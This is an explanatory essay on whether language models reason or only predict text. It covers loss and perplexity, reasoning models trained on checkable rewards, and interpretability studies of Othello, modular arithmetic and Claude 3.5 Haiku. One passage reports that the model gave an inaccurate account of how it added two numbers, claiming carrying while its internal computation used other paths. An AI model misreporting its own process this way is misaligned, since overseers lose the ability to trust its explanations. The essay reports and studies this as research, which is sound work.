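# Text prediction and reasoning in language models, and what the difference means for science

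## What a language model does, and what would count as reasoning

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers train the largest ones on trillions of words, and the resulting systems answer questions, write software and prove new theorems. People disagree about how they do it. Some think a system that learned by predicting text can only blend patterns from that text. Others think prediction and the training that now follows it have produced something close to human reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the answer determines what people can trust AI to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

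### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed list. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token on the list being next, which is called next-token prediction. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which "be" might get the highest probability. To write, the program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program produces even a ten-page answer this way, one token at a time.

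Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. That number is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln P(next token | text so far)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The loss is only 0.22 at a probability of 0.8, 4.6 at 0.01, and zero at 1. Because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the passage's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. After each batch of text, an optimisation program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula has no term for truth or logic, so any kind of computation that raises the probability of the right token will lower the loss.

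The loss also measures compression. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits that an ideal code needs to store the token (2.3 bits at a probability of 0.2), so a better predictor is also a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), relies on this equivalence and argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence of one such predictor. Pachocki proposes measuring progress by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.2 would have a perplexity of 5, as if it faced five equally likely tokens each time.

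By this measure, prediction is improving faster than before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code, so the figures may not apply to other text, such as chemistry papers.

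### How developers build on prediction

Most leading companies keep their methods secret, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion weights and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the team trained the model to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. A model at this stage, called a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The team then continued with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

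The team generated about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text by machine for the model family as a whole, and its published datasets include worked solutions in mathematics, reasoning about code, and planning. "It only predicts text" means something different for a model whose developers deliberately filled its training text with worked reasoning than for one trained mostly on what people happened to post online.

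The team then used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to train five separate versions of the model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to abstain from answering). Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer where it could run programs). A verifier, which is a program or procedure that decides whether an outcome is correct, scored the result, and the training algorithm changed the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The team merged the five versions into one model and finished by training it on demonstrations.

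Training on checkable rewards uses questions whose answers can be checked. It is the usual way to make a reasoning model, which writes out steps before it answers. In the procedure that Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, the model receives a question, produces intermediate tokens, and ends with a specially marked answer. A program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes sequences that end in correct answers more probable. The algorithm typically doesn't reward or penalize the intermediate tokens directly, so a faulty derivation that ends in the correct answer receives the full reward.

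The text of those steps is the chain of thought. The model produces it with the same loop as before, computing each new token from the text so far, including the earlier steps. So a reasoning model still works mechanically by next-token prediction, but the probabilities mean something different. In a base model, they estimate how a text from the training data would continue. Training on rewards shifts them towards tokens that tend to lead to a correct answer.

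A model can also use tools through the loop. It writes a search query or code, other software runs it, and the result goes into the text. Some systems also send proofs to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Mitchell and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati both say that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides and verifies the model's output. A system can therefore be reliable even if its model makes many guesses, which makes it harder to tell how much credit the model deserves.

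### Memorisation, interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose the training text contains many sums, none with numbers longer than three digits, and one of them is 212 + 345 = 557. A model that answers 557 to that sum may only be reproducing the text, which is memorisation. The sum 213 + 346 is not in the text, but many similar sums are, and a model could reach 559 by blending them, which is interpolation. Adding two forty-digit numbers correctly is extrapolation, because numbers that long are outside the range of the training text. Someone who has learned to add in columns, carrying from right to left, uses the same method for all three sums.

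Pure memorisation is the easiest account to rule out. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every possible exchange in a giant table. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from this machine. They reproduce some training passages word for word, but they also produce text that is not in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. The serious dispute is over whether they interpolate between training examples or extrapolate beyond them.

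That dispute is harder to settle than the example suggests, because it depends on what counts as similar. The sum 999 + 1 is close in size to 998 + 1, but it needs three carries and the other needs none. Outside arithmetic, researchers have no agreed measure of similarity. They also seldom know what was in the training data, which may have included the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to be asked may have had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

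### Three tests of reasoning

A name can lead people to assume that a program reasons before they have any evidence. McDermott (1976) warned in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what was to be shown, and may mislead many people, especially the researcher. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same paper, retells a related example, in which a program that files HAPPINESS under STATE-OF-MIND looks much less impressive once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073. "Reasoning model" and "chain of thought" are similar names, standard and convenient, but they are not evidence that anything reasons.

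Quanta Magazine gives a working definition of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. This definition provides three separate tests for whether a model is reasoning. A model asked to multiply 17 by 24, for example, might write that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and the total is 408.

**Validity** means that the conclusion follows from the steps. Here it does, and anyone can check that from the page. Validity does not guarantee truth. "All metals sink in water; lithium is a metal; therefore lithium sinks" is valid, but lithium floats.

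**Generality** means that the same procedure works on unfamiliar content, such as longer numbers or digits written in invented symbols. This test rests on a distinction by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which Millière and Buckner apply to language models. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, while the rule that takes "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works whatever P and Q are about. The test should not require perfection, because people would fail it. They are more willing to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable.

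**Causal role** concerns whether the steps produce the answer. To test this, one can change 68 to 78 in the model's text and let it continue. If the total becomes 418, the model used that step. If the model still writes 408 without mentioning the error, it got the answer some other way. Researchers can apply the same test to steps inside the network by altering an internal quantity and observing the output.

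A model can pass one test and fail another. For example, it might recall 408 and then write a derivation that is valid but played no causal role in producing the answer. Or it might produce its answers with a procedure that fails beyond three digits. Such cases are plausible, since experiments on written steps have found both invalid steps before correct answers and steps with little influence on the answer.

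### The positions

The most famous sceptical phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the social risks of large models. The paper argues that a language pairs form with meaning, but the training data contain only form. The model is therefore a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by their probabilities, hence "stochastic" (random). It also argues that readers supply the coherence they find in the model's text, because people interpret any fluent text as if someone meant something by it.

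Their examples were models such as GPT-3, which came years before training on checkable rewards became common. That matters to the argument because a verifier adds information about whether an answer was right, which text alone does not supply. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make the related argument that later training on human preferences, which favours factual accuracy, can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world.

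Kambhampati calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing and matching as it goes, whereas a database returns exactly what was put into it. Kambhampati thinks this explains both the apparent creativity of models and their hallucinations, the false statements that they present as fact. If he is right, performance should drop when a familiar problem appears in unfamiliar words. His group found such a drop in GPT-4 when they renamed the objects and actions in planning problems.

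This position has shifted somewhat with the arrival of reasoning models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from the same group, called OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs", under a heading about a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. In 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval remained a working hypothesis even for reasoning models. He placed it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

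Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, take the middle position that models extrapolate from their training data and that the prompt steers them to the relevant part. Their main evidence is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. It has picked up the rule "add the numbers, then add one", though the usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11. They argue that this refutes the view of models as stochastic parrots. It does show that models don't just repeat common strings, but 12 is also the most likely continuation of the whole prompt, so the example is compatible with next-token prediction.

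Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also use "extrapolation" in a broader sense than the forty-digit sum above illustrates. They mean any estimate beyond the known data, including wrong ones, and they explain hallucination as extrapolation that falls outside the correct range. They place the limit of current models between understanding and application. A student who has learned what a verb is can pick out verbs in a familiar language, while a linguist can work out the parts of speech of a language nobody has yet analysed. In their view, models lack the linguist's ability.

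Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is at the other end of the debate. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. When asked whether outside help such as Lean had played a part, Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the whole point was that the model was "reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary of that chain of thought, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. Readers can therefore check whether the proof is valid, but they cannot test the causal role of steps they have not seen. Bubeck also regards new solutions to open problems as evidence that models have gone beyond recombining existing knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* adds that whether scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination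 plus a bit of reasoning remains an open philosophical question.

### Could any behaviour be enough?

Some philosophers think that no performance could settle whether a model reasons. Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something, a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion. On this view, if models have no beliefs, they do not reason, however good their proofs. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a similar conclusion by considering truth and meaning. When asked why a car will not start on a cold morning, a model may list a weak battery and thick oil, then choose the battery, as a mechanic would. On their account, the model has strung together probable sentences about car trouble without understanding cars or being able to verify the explanation.

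The claim that reasoning requires belief or a grasp of truth is about the concept of reasoning, so no experiment can refute it. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject it because it may also exclude unconscious human reasoning and the reasoning of animals. Floridi and colleagues also offer an empirical explanation of why models sometimes outperform people, which evidence could refute. They say the models have probably been trained on many similar examples. This explanation is much less convincing when a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before than when it passes a professional exam.

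### Four questions that the debate runs together

Much of the disagreement about whether language models reason comes from confusing four questions: what developers trained the model to do, what it computes, what text it produces, and whether its answers are right.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a common mistake, which is to argue that because developers trained a model to minimise prediction error, it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. This argument overlooks later training, which has other objectives. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of the system. The training objective doesn't determine whether a network adds by recalling sums or by carrying digits. Finding out requires examining the network's internals or carefully testing its behaviour.

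When Bubeck invites us to read the chain of thought, he uses an answer to the third question to answer the second. The text can show that an argument is valid, but whether the model used that argument depends on the argument's causal role in producing the answer. Sceptics make the same kind of inference when they find nonsense in the steps and conclude that no orderly computation took place, but the computation may have happened inside the network without leaving a trace in the text.

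Correctness is the easiest of the four to establish in mathematics, but often the hardest in a laboratory science. A proof that passes a sound check is correct whatever produced it. A wrong answer does not by itself show that the model's procedure was unsound, because the model may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a limit on how much it can write.

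## What a network can learn from predicting text

A program can predict the word after "once upon a" just by counting which words follow which. Counting fails when the writer worked out the next word by calculation or inference. A model can predict such a word reliably only if it does something equivalent.

### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose that a weather diary continues "Tomorrow will be" with "wet" 70% of the time and "dry" 30% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. An overconfident model that gives "wet" 90% averages 0.76, and one that splits its probability evenly averages 0.69. No other choice gets as low as 0.61. In general, if p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's,

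average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from a mismatch between p and q, and it is zero only when they are identical. Training can reduce only the divergence.

Now suppose the diarist always notes the barometer reading on the line before, and writes "wet" whenever it is below a certain value. A model that has learned this rule has a loss of zero, while a model that only counts words still has a loss of 0.61. The true probabilities depend on everything earlier in the text, so a model gets the lowest loss by using the earlier text the way the writer did.

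Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which Alan Thompson published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His example is a detective novel in which, on the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the criminal's name. To predict the next word, a reader has to have followed the clues. Sutskever concludes that better prediction means more understanding. He holds that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", a line that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) also quotes.

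The detective-novel example is convincing for a perfect predictor, but much less so for a real one. With eight suspects, a blind guess gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1, on a single token. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the crime would therefore lower the average loss by only about 0.00002. A network could also get some of that gain without solving the crime, since the culprit is rarely the first suspect and reviews of popular novels give away the ending. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct token, regardless of whether it used inference or such a shortcut.

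*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) supports part of the argument with a theorem about recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a working memory. The theorem considers a small checking program that reads a prompt and the next k tokens and looks for a flaw, such as an invalid step in a derivation. If the program flags the model's text more often than real text by a margin α, then shifting the model's probabilities away from the flagged continuations lowers the average loss by at least α²/(4k). For a margin of 10 percentage points over 20 tokens, that is 0.000125. So once a slightly larger network can no longer reduce the loss appreciably, no checker of that size can distinguish the model's text from real text. If the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network can check, the model's derivations will almost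 always be correct too.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a network of a given size, which nobody can guarantee in practice. The bound on the network's running time grows faster than exponentially with k. The theorem covers only prompts drawn from the same source as the training text.

Real models also match some distributions better than others. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that the more ambiguous the next token is, the harder its distribution is to learn accurately, because it takes more capacity to store and more training steps to fit. By this account, the diary without the barometer is harder to match than a sum, which has one right continuation.

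Predicting a text perfectly can take more ability than writing it did. In an example from Cao and Vempala, someone can write "The prime factors of 49990139543 are..." by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor the number, which is far harder. This partly supports Sutskever, who in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel disputed the common objection that a model trained to imitate people can at best equal them. But training may not supply the ability that perfect prediction requires. Cao and Vempala show that if factoring is intractable, as is usually assumed, a model of any given size will fail once the numbers are large enough.

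### A million sums

Addition shows why a procedure can work better than memorizing answers. There are 1,000 whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a table of every sum of two of them needs 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, entries. Someone adding in columns needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a few rules: start at the right, add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, carry 1 if the result is 10 or more, and move left.

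If the training text contains 10,000 of these sums, a table can reproduce all of them with zero loss but has no entries for the other 990,000. On a new sum, the best it could do is assign each of the 1,999 possible answers a probability equal to how often it comes up, for an average loss of about 7.4. The column procedure has zero loss on both old and new sums. Training therefore pushes the weights away from the table as long as it keeps supplying new sums, and more strongly when the number of weights is limited.

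A model can also improve on a table without learning the column procedure. It could get the answer's last digit from the last digits of the numbers and estimate the first digit from their rough size. It would often get the middle digit wrong, but its loss would still be far below 7.4. Loss on arithmetic can therefore fall even when a model has learned only a set of partial methods.

### What the training text leaves undetermined

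Even a perfect score on predicting text wouldn't show which procedure a network had learned. Suppose one program adds numbers in columns, and another does the same for numbers of up to three digits but answers 7 for anything longer. If the training text contains no numbers longer than three digits, the two programs have exactly the same loss, however much text there is. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the data do not single out one function.

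In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on strings that contain some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab and aaabbb. Every such string obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in the training text. A model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's, but whether it does so has no effect on the loss.

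The network balanced the letters after 43.7% of such prompts on average, while an untrained network never did. Reizinger and his co-authors call this rule extrapolation. They then trained two more networks with extra data, which encouraged balancing in one and discouraged it in the other. All three reached the same minimal loss on test strings but balanced the letters at widely different rates.

Large language models train on such varied text that few prompts are likely to have a probability of exactly zero. The same paper also covers prompts that are very rare. It proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a model can be arbitrarily close to a good in-context learner in KL divergence and still fail to learn from examples in its prompt. Long prompts full of worked examples are so rare that errors on them barely change the average. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and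 the model is contrived. Actual language models do learn in context, so something other than their low loss must explain why.

Inductive bias is the tendency of a network's design and training algorithm to arrive at some functions rather than others. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, compared five designs on six artificial languages. In one language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, and the transformer reached nearly equal test losses on it, 0.276 and 0.277. When the prompt wrongly began with a, the LSTM still kept the number of a's even 86% of the time and the transformer 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. The transformer's score varied so much between the five training runs that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The transformer did better than the LSTM on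 the languages with more complex grammars, so neither design is better at extrapolating in general.

Mészáros and colleagues propose that when several rules fit the data equally well, an ideal predictor would extrapolate the simplest ones. Nobody can compute that ideal exactly, but in the experiment with equal numbers of a's and b's, their transformer learned the easier rule first and the full pattern later. A bias towards simplicity would favour the rule of adding in columns over the rule of adding in columns and then answering 7.

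A network can also learn the general method during training and then lose it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied questions such as "What is the birthplace of the mother of a?", which a model has to answer without writing down who the mother is. They invented a world with two separate groups of 500 entities. The training text contained single facts about both groups but combined facts only about the first, so a method that works only for the first group fits the text as well as a general one. Three existing designs answered at most 1.2% of the combined questions about the second group. One of the paper's new designs, which feeds the intermediate entity back in as if it were a token, answered nearly all of them when its training covered only the final answers.

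When that design was trained on every token, as a real language model is, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined. One of the six runs ended at 14%. The model could still recall both facts, but it could no longer perform the second step of combining them. These networks have about 3.4 million weights, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model, so the decline may not occur at full scale.

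### Orbits with and without gravity

In physics, two models can predict the same data equally well while only one contains the underlying law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that accurately predicted the positions of planets. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and the law changed depending on which subset of the data they used.

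In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to tokens. The earlier setup had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. When they used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it computed forces instead.

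An ellipse is enough to predict the rest of a known orbit, but a force law can also be used to predict what happens when a second star passes by. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a law by predicting the next position. The researchers already knew the law, though, and chose the restriction on the network because Newton's equations depend only on the recent past. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to choose.

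### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe a different kind of limit in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable, so it can't give a useful reply.

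Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained on expressions alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it has. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the debate back to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

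That conclusion follows almost immediately if meaning is defined as a link to something outside the text. But some philosophers hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and in the inferences it supports, and text is full of those. In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever gives an example that fits this view. Networks that had only processed text could still report that red is more like orange than like blue. He argues that visual information gets into text slowly, so what is hard to learn from a few billion words becomes easier with trillions. He sees no hard line between what text can and cannot teach, only a difference in how much text or image data is needed to learn the same thing. This is a good reply to the claim that text carries no information about the world, but it doesn't show that the network knows what red looks like.

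The bear example is weaker than it seems, because the octopus fails partly for lack of data. The islanders had never discussed bears, whereas the web has many descriptions of bears, sticks and what happens when someone uses a stick against a bear. Experiments can test whether a model gives good advice about an unfamiliar object, however one defines meaning. Many current systems also learn from images and from the results of running programs, so the argument does not apply to them in its original form.

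*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Matthew Kelly, 2026) argues that a model which compresses its training text keeps the recurring patterns but loses the connection between each statement and the evidence behind it. This loss matters in science, where a sentence such as "we measured a melting point of 180 °C" normally refers to a particular sample measured on a particular day. A model can learn to write such sentences perfectly even when no sample exists.

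### A rule that exists only in the prompt

A model that answers 12 to the modified-addition prompt, "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", seems to have inferred the rule from the two earlier sums. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) makes it hard to believe that such answers come from similar puzzles in the training text. The researchers gave six models sums of numbers from 0 to 999 with every answer one too high, and excluded any test whose correct answer already appeared among the examples, so copying could not help. All six models improved with more examples, and the best two were nearly perfect after eight. The web is unlikely to contain enough of these wrong-by-one sums to cover all million pairs of numbers. In one model, removing six components brought back ordinary addition, with every ordinary sum correct. This suggests that the model adds first and applies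 the "plus one" separately.

To find the most likely next token in this prompt, a model has to work out a rule from two examples and apply it to a third case. The examples don't determine the rule, just as the training text doesn't determine the model. "Add one to the sum" fits both examples, but so does "add one to the sum if it is below 100". Models settle on the simpler rule, which is another effect of inductive bias.

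### An interface and a training signal

"It only predicts the next token" is a fair description of a base model's output and training signal. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusted its weights based on errors in those probabilities. These facts don't settle how the model arrives at the probabilities, and producing text one token at a time doesn't rule out reasoning.

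Kelly makes the point with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a language model, the problem is next-token prediction and the physical parts are chips multiplying matrices, but neither description gives the procedure. Kelly compares calling the model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain why the river runs where it does.

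## What trained networks compute inside

To find out how a model gets its answers, researchers have to look inside the network. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part copies information between the positions of different tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, simple units that each output one number. The network's activity is the set of values that all these parts take while it processes a particular text. Anyone who has the weights can record all these values, but it is hard to work out what they represent and what they do.

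### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that researchers train to recover some quantity from a network's activity. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues gave Llama3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their probes could recover the correct answer from the activity at the last position in the prompt, but only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the later layers produce it.

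A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and record its activity. Then they run the original prompt and overwrite the output of one part with the recorded value. If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, the answer depends on that part. Researchers also test this by switching a part off (ablation) or adding a chosen set of numbers to the activity (steering).

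A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Nikankin and colleagues found an arithmetic circuit in which a few attention heads (separate units of the attention part) copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later MLPs produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit alone kept 96% of the full model's performance by their measure.

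### A board game and a circle

Some of the clearest early results came from small networks that learned a single task. One was Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. A written record of a game lists only the squares played. A person would have to reconstruct the board from this record to tell which moves are legal.

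*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer on records of moves in Othello games, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. Probes recovered the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Changing that activity to encode a different board changed the predicted moves to fit the new board.

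The original probes classified discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the board is easier to read if the probe instead classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's. A probe's success therefore depends partly on whether researchers have guessed the right quantity to probe for. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

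Such a network's internal representation of the board may still be incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained several Othello models further to output the whole board. Even when some discs were wrong, the predicted board often allowed the same moves as the real one. The models had originally been trained only to predict moves, and they had apparently learned about as much of the board as that required. This knowledge was still useful, since a transformer that had trained on Othello games learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same design without that training.

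The other well-known task is modular addition, which gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on such sums. At first the networks memorised the training sums and failed on others. Much later in training, they began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

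Nanda and colleagues then worked out the whole procedure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also sets out its steps. Suppose the fixed number is 113 and the task is to add a and b.

1. The network turns a into an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which mark a point on a circle. It does the same for b, and repeats this for several values of k.
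2. The attention and MLP parts combine the two angles, using the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb. The result is a point at the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, the output stage computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for the different values of k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

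For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. With k = 1, each unit is one 113th of a full turn, so 150 units go once around the circle and stop at 37, which gives the remainder without any division. But k = 1 alone barely separates neighbouring answers, since the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. With k = 40, 38 scores −0.61, so the total across values of k clearly favours 37.

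The researchers confirmed this account by removing individual frequencies (values of k) from the network's activity. They also found that during training the network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the circuit for rotation, and finally removed what it had memorised. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers act as noise that hampers the general method until the network removes them. The sudden improvement on new sums therefore came at the end of a gradual change.

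So a network trained only to give the right answer can move from memorizing answers to computing them with an exact, general procedure. The procedure is general only across the 113 numbers the network can represent.

### Facts and sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A large language model is harder to interpret because its neurons often serve several unrelated functions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for its MLPs made up of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. They treated the resulting graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or boosting features in the original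 model.

In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", so the model was doing more than repeating a memorised sentence. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Zhang and Chen's small networks failed to extend this kind of two-step recall to new entities. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

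Other features worked across languages. The team gave the model prompts for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt. Each time, the model produced a synonym in the language of the original prompt. This is good evidence that the model represents the operation separately from the language, although the team had to boost the new features to six times their normal strength.

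To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum and led to a feature for totals near 92. The other used only the last digits, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last-digit path resembles the table of single-digit sums that children memorise, but the model gets the tens digit from the estimate instead of by carrying.

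The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises, for example in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the volume's year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model uses this very narrow feature in contexts that have little in common on the surface.

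The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for its answer showed the same two paths as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. A model's later account of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence of how it did so, though we can infer little from this about steps that it writes before answering.

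### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a model looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line, even though it outputs one token at a time. The researchers had set out to show that it looks for one only at the end.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The "rabbit" features also made the earlier word "like" more probable, because "like" leads naturally to a comparison. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at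 the line break, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans.

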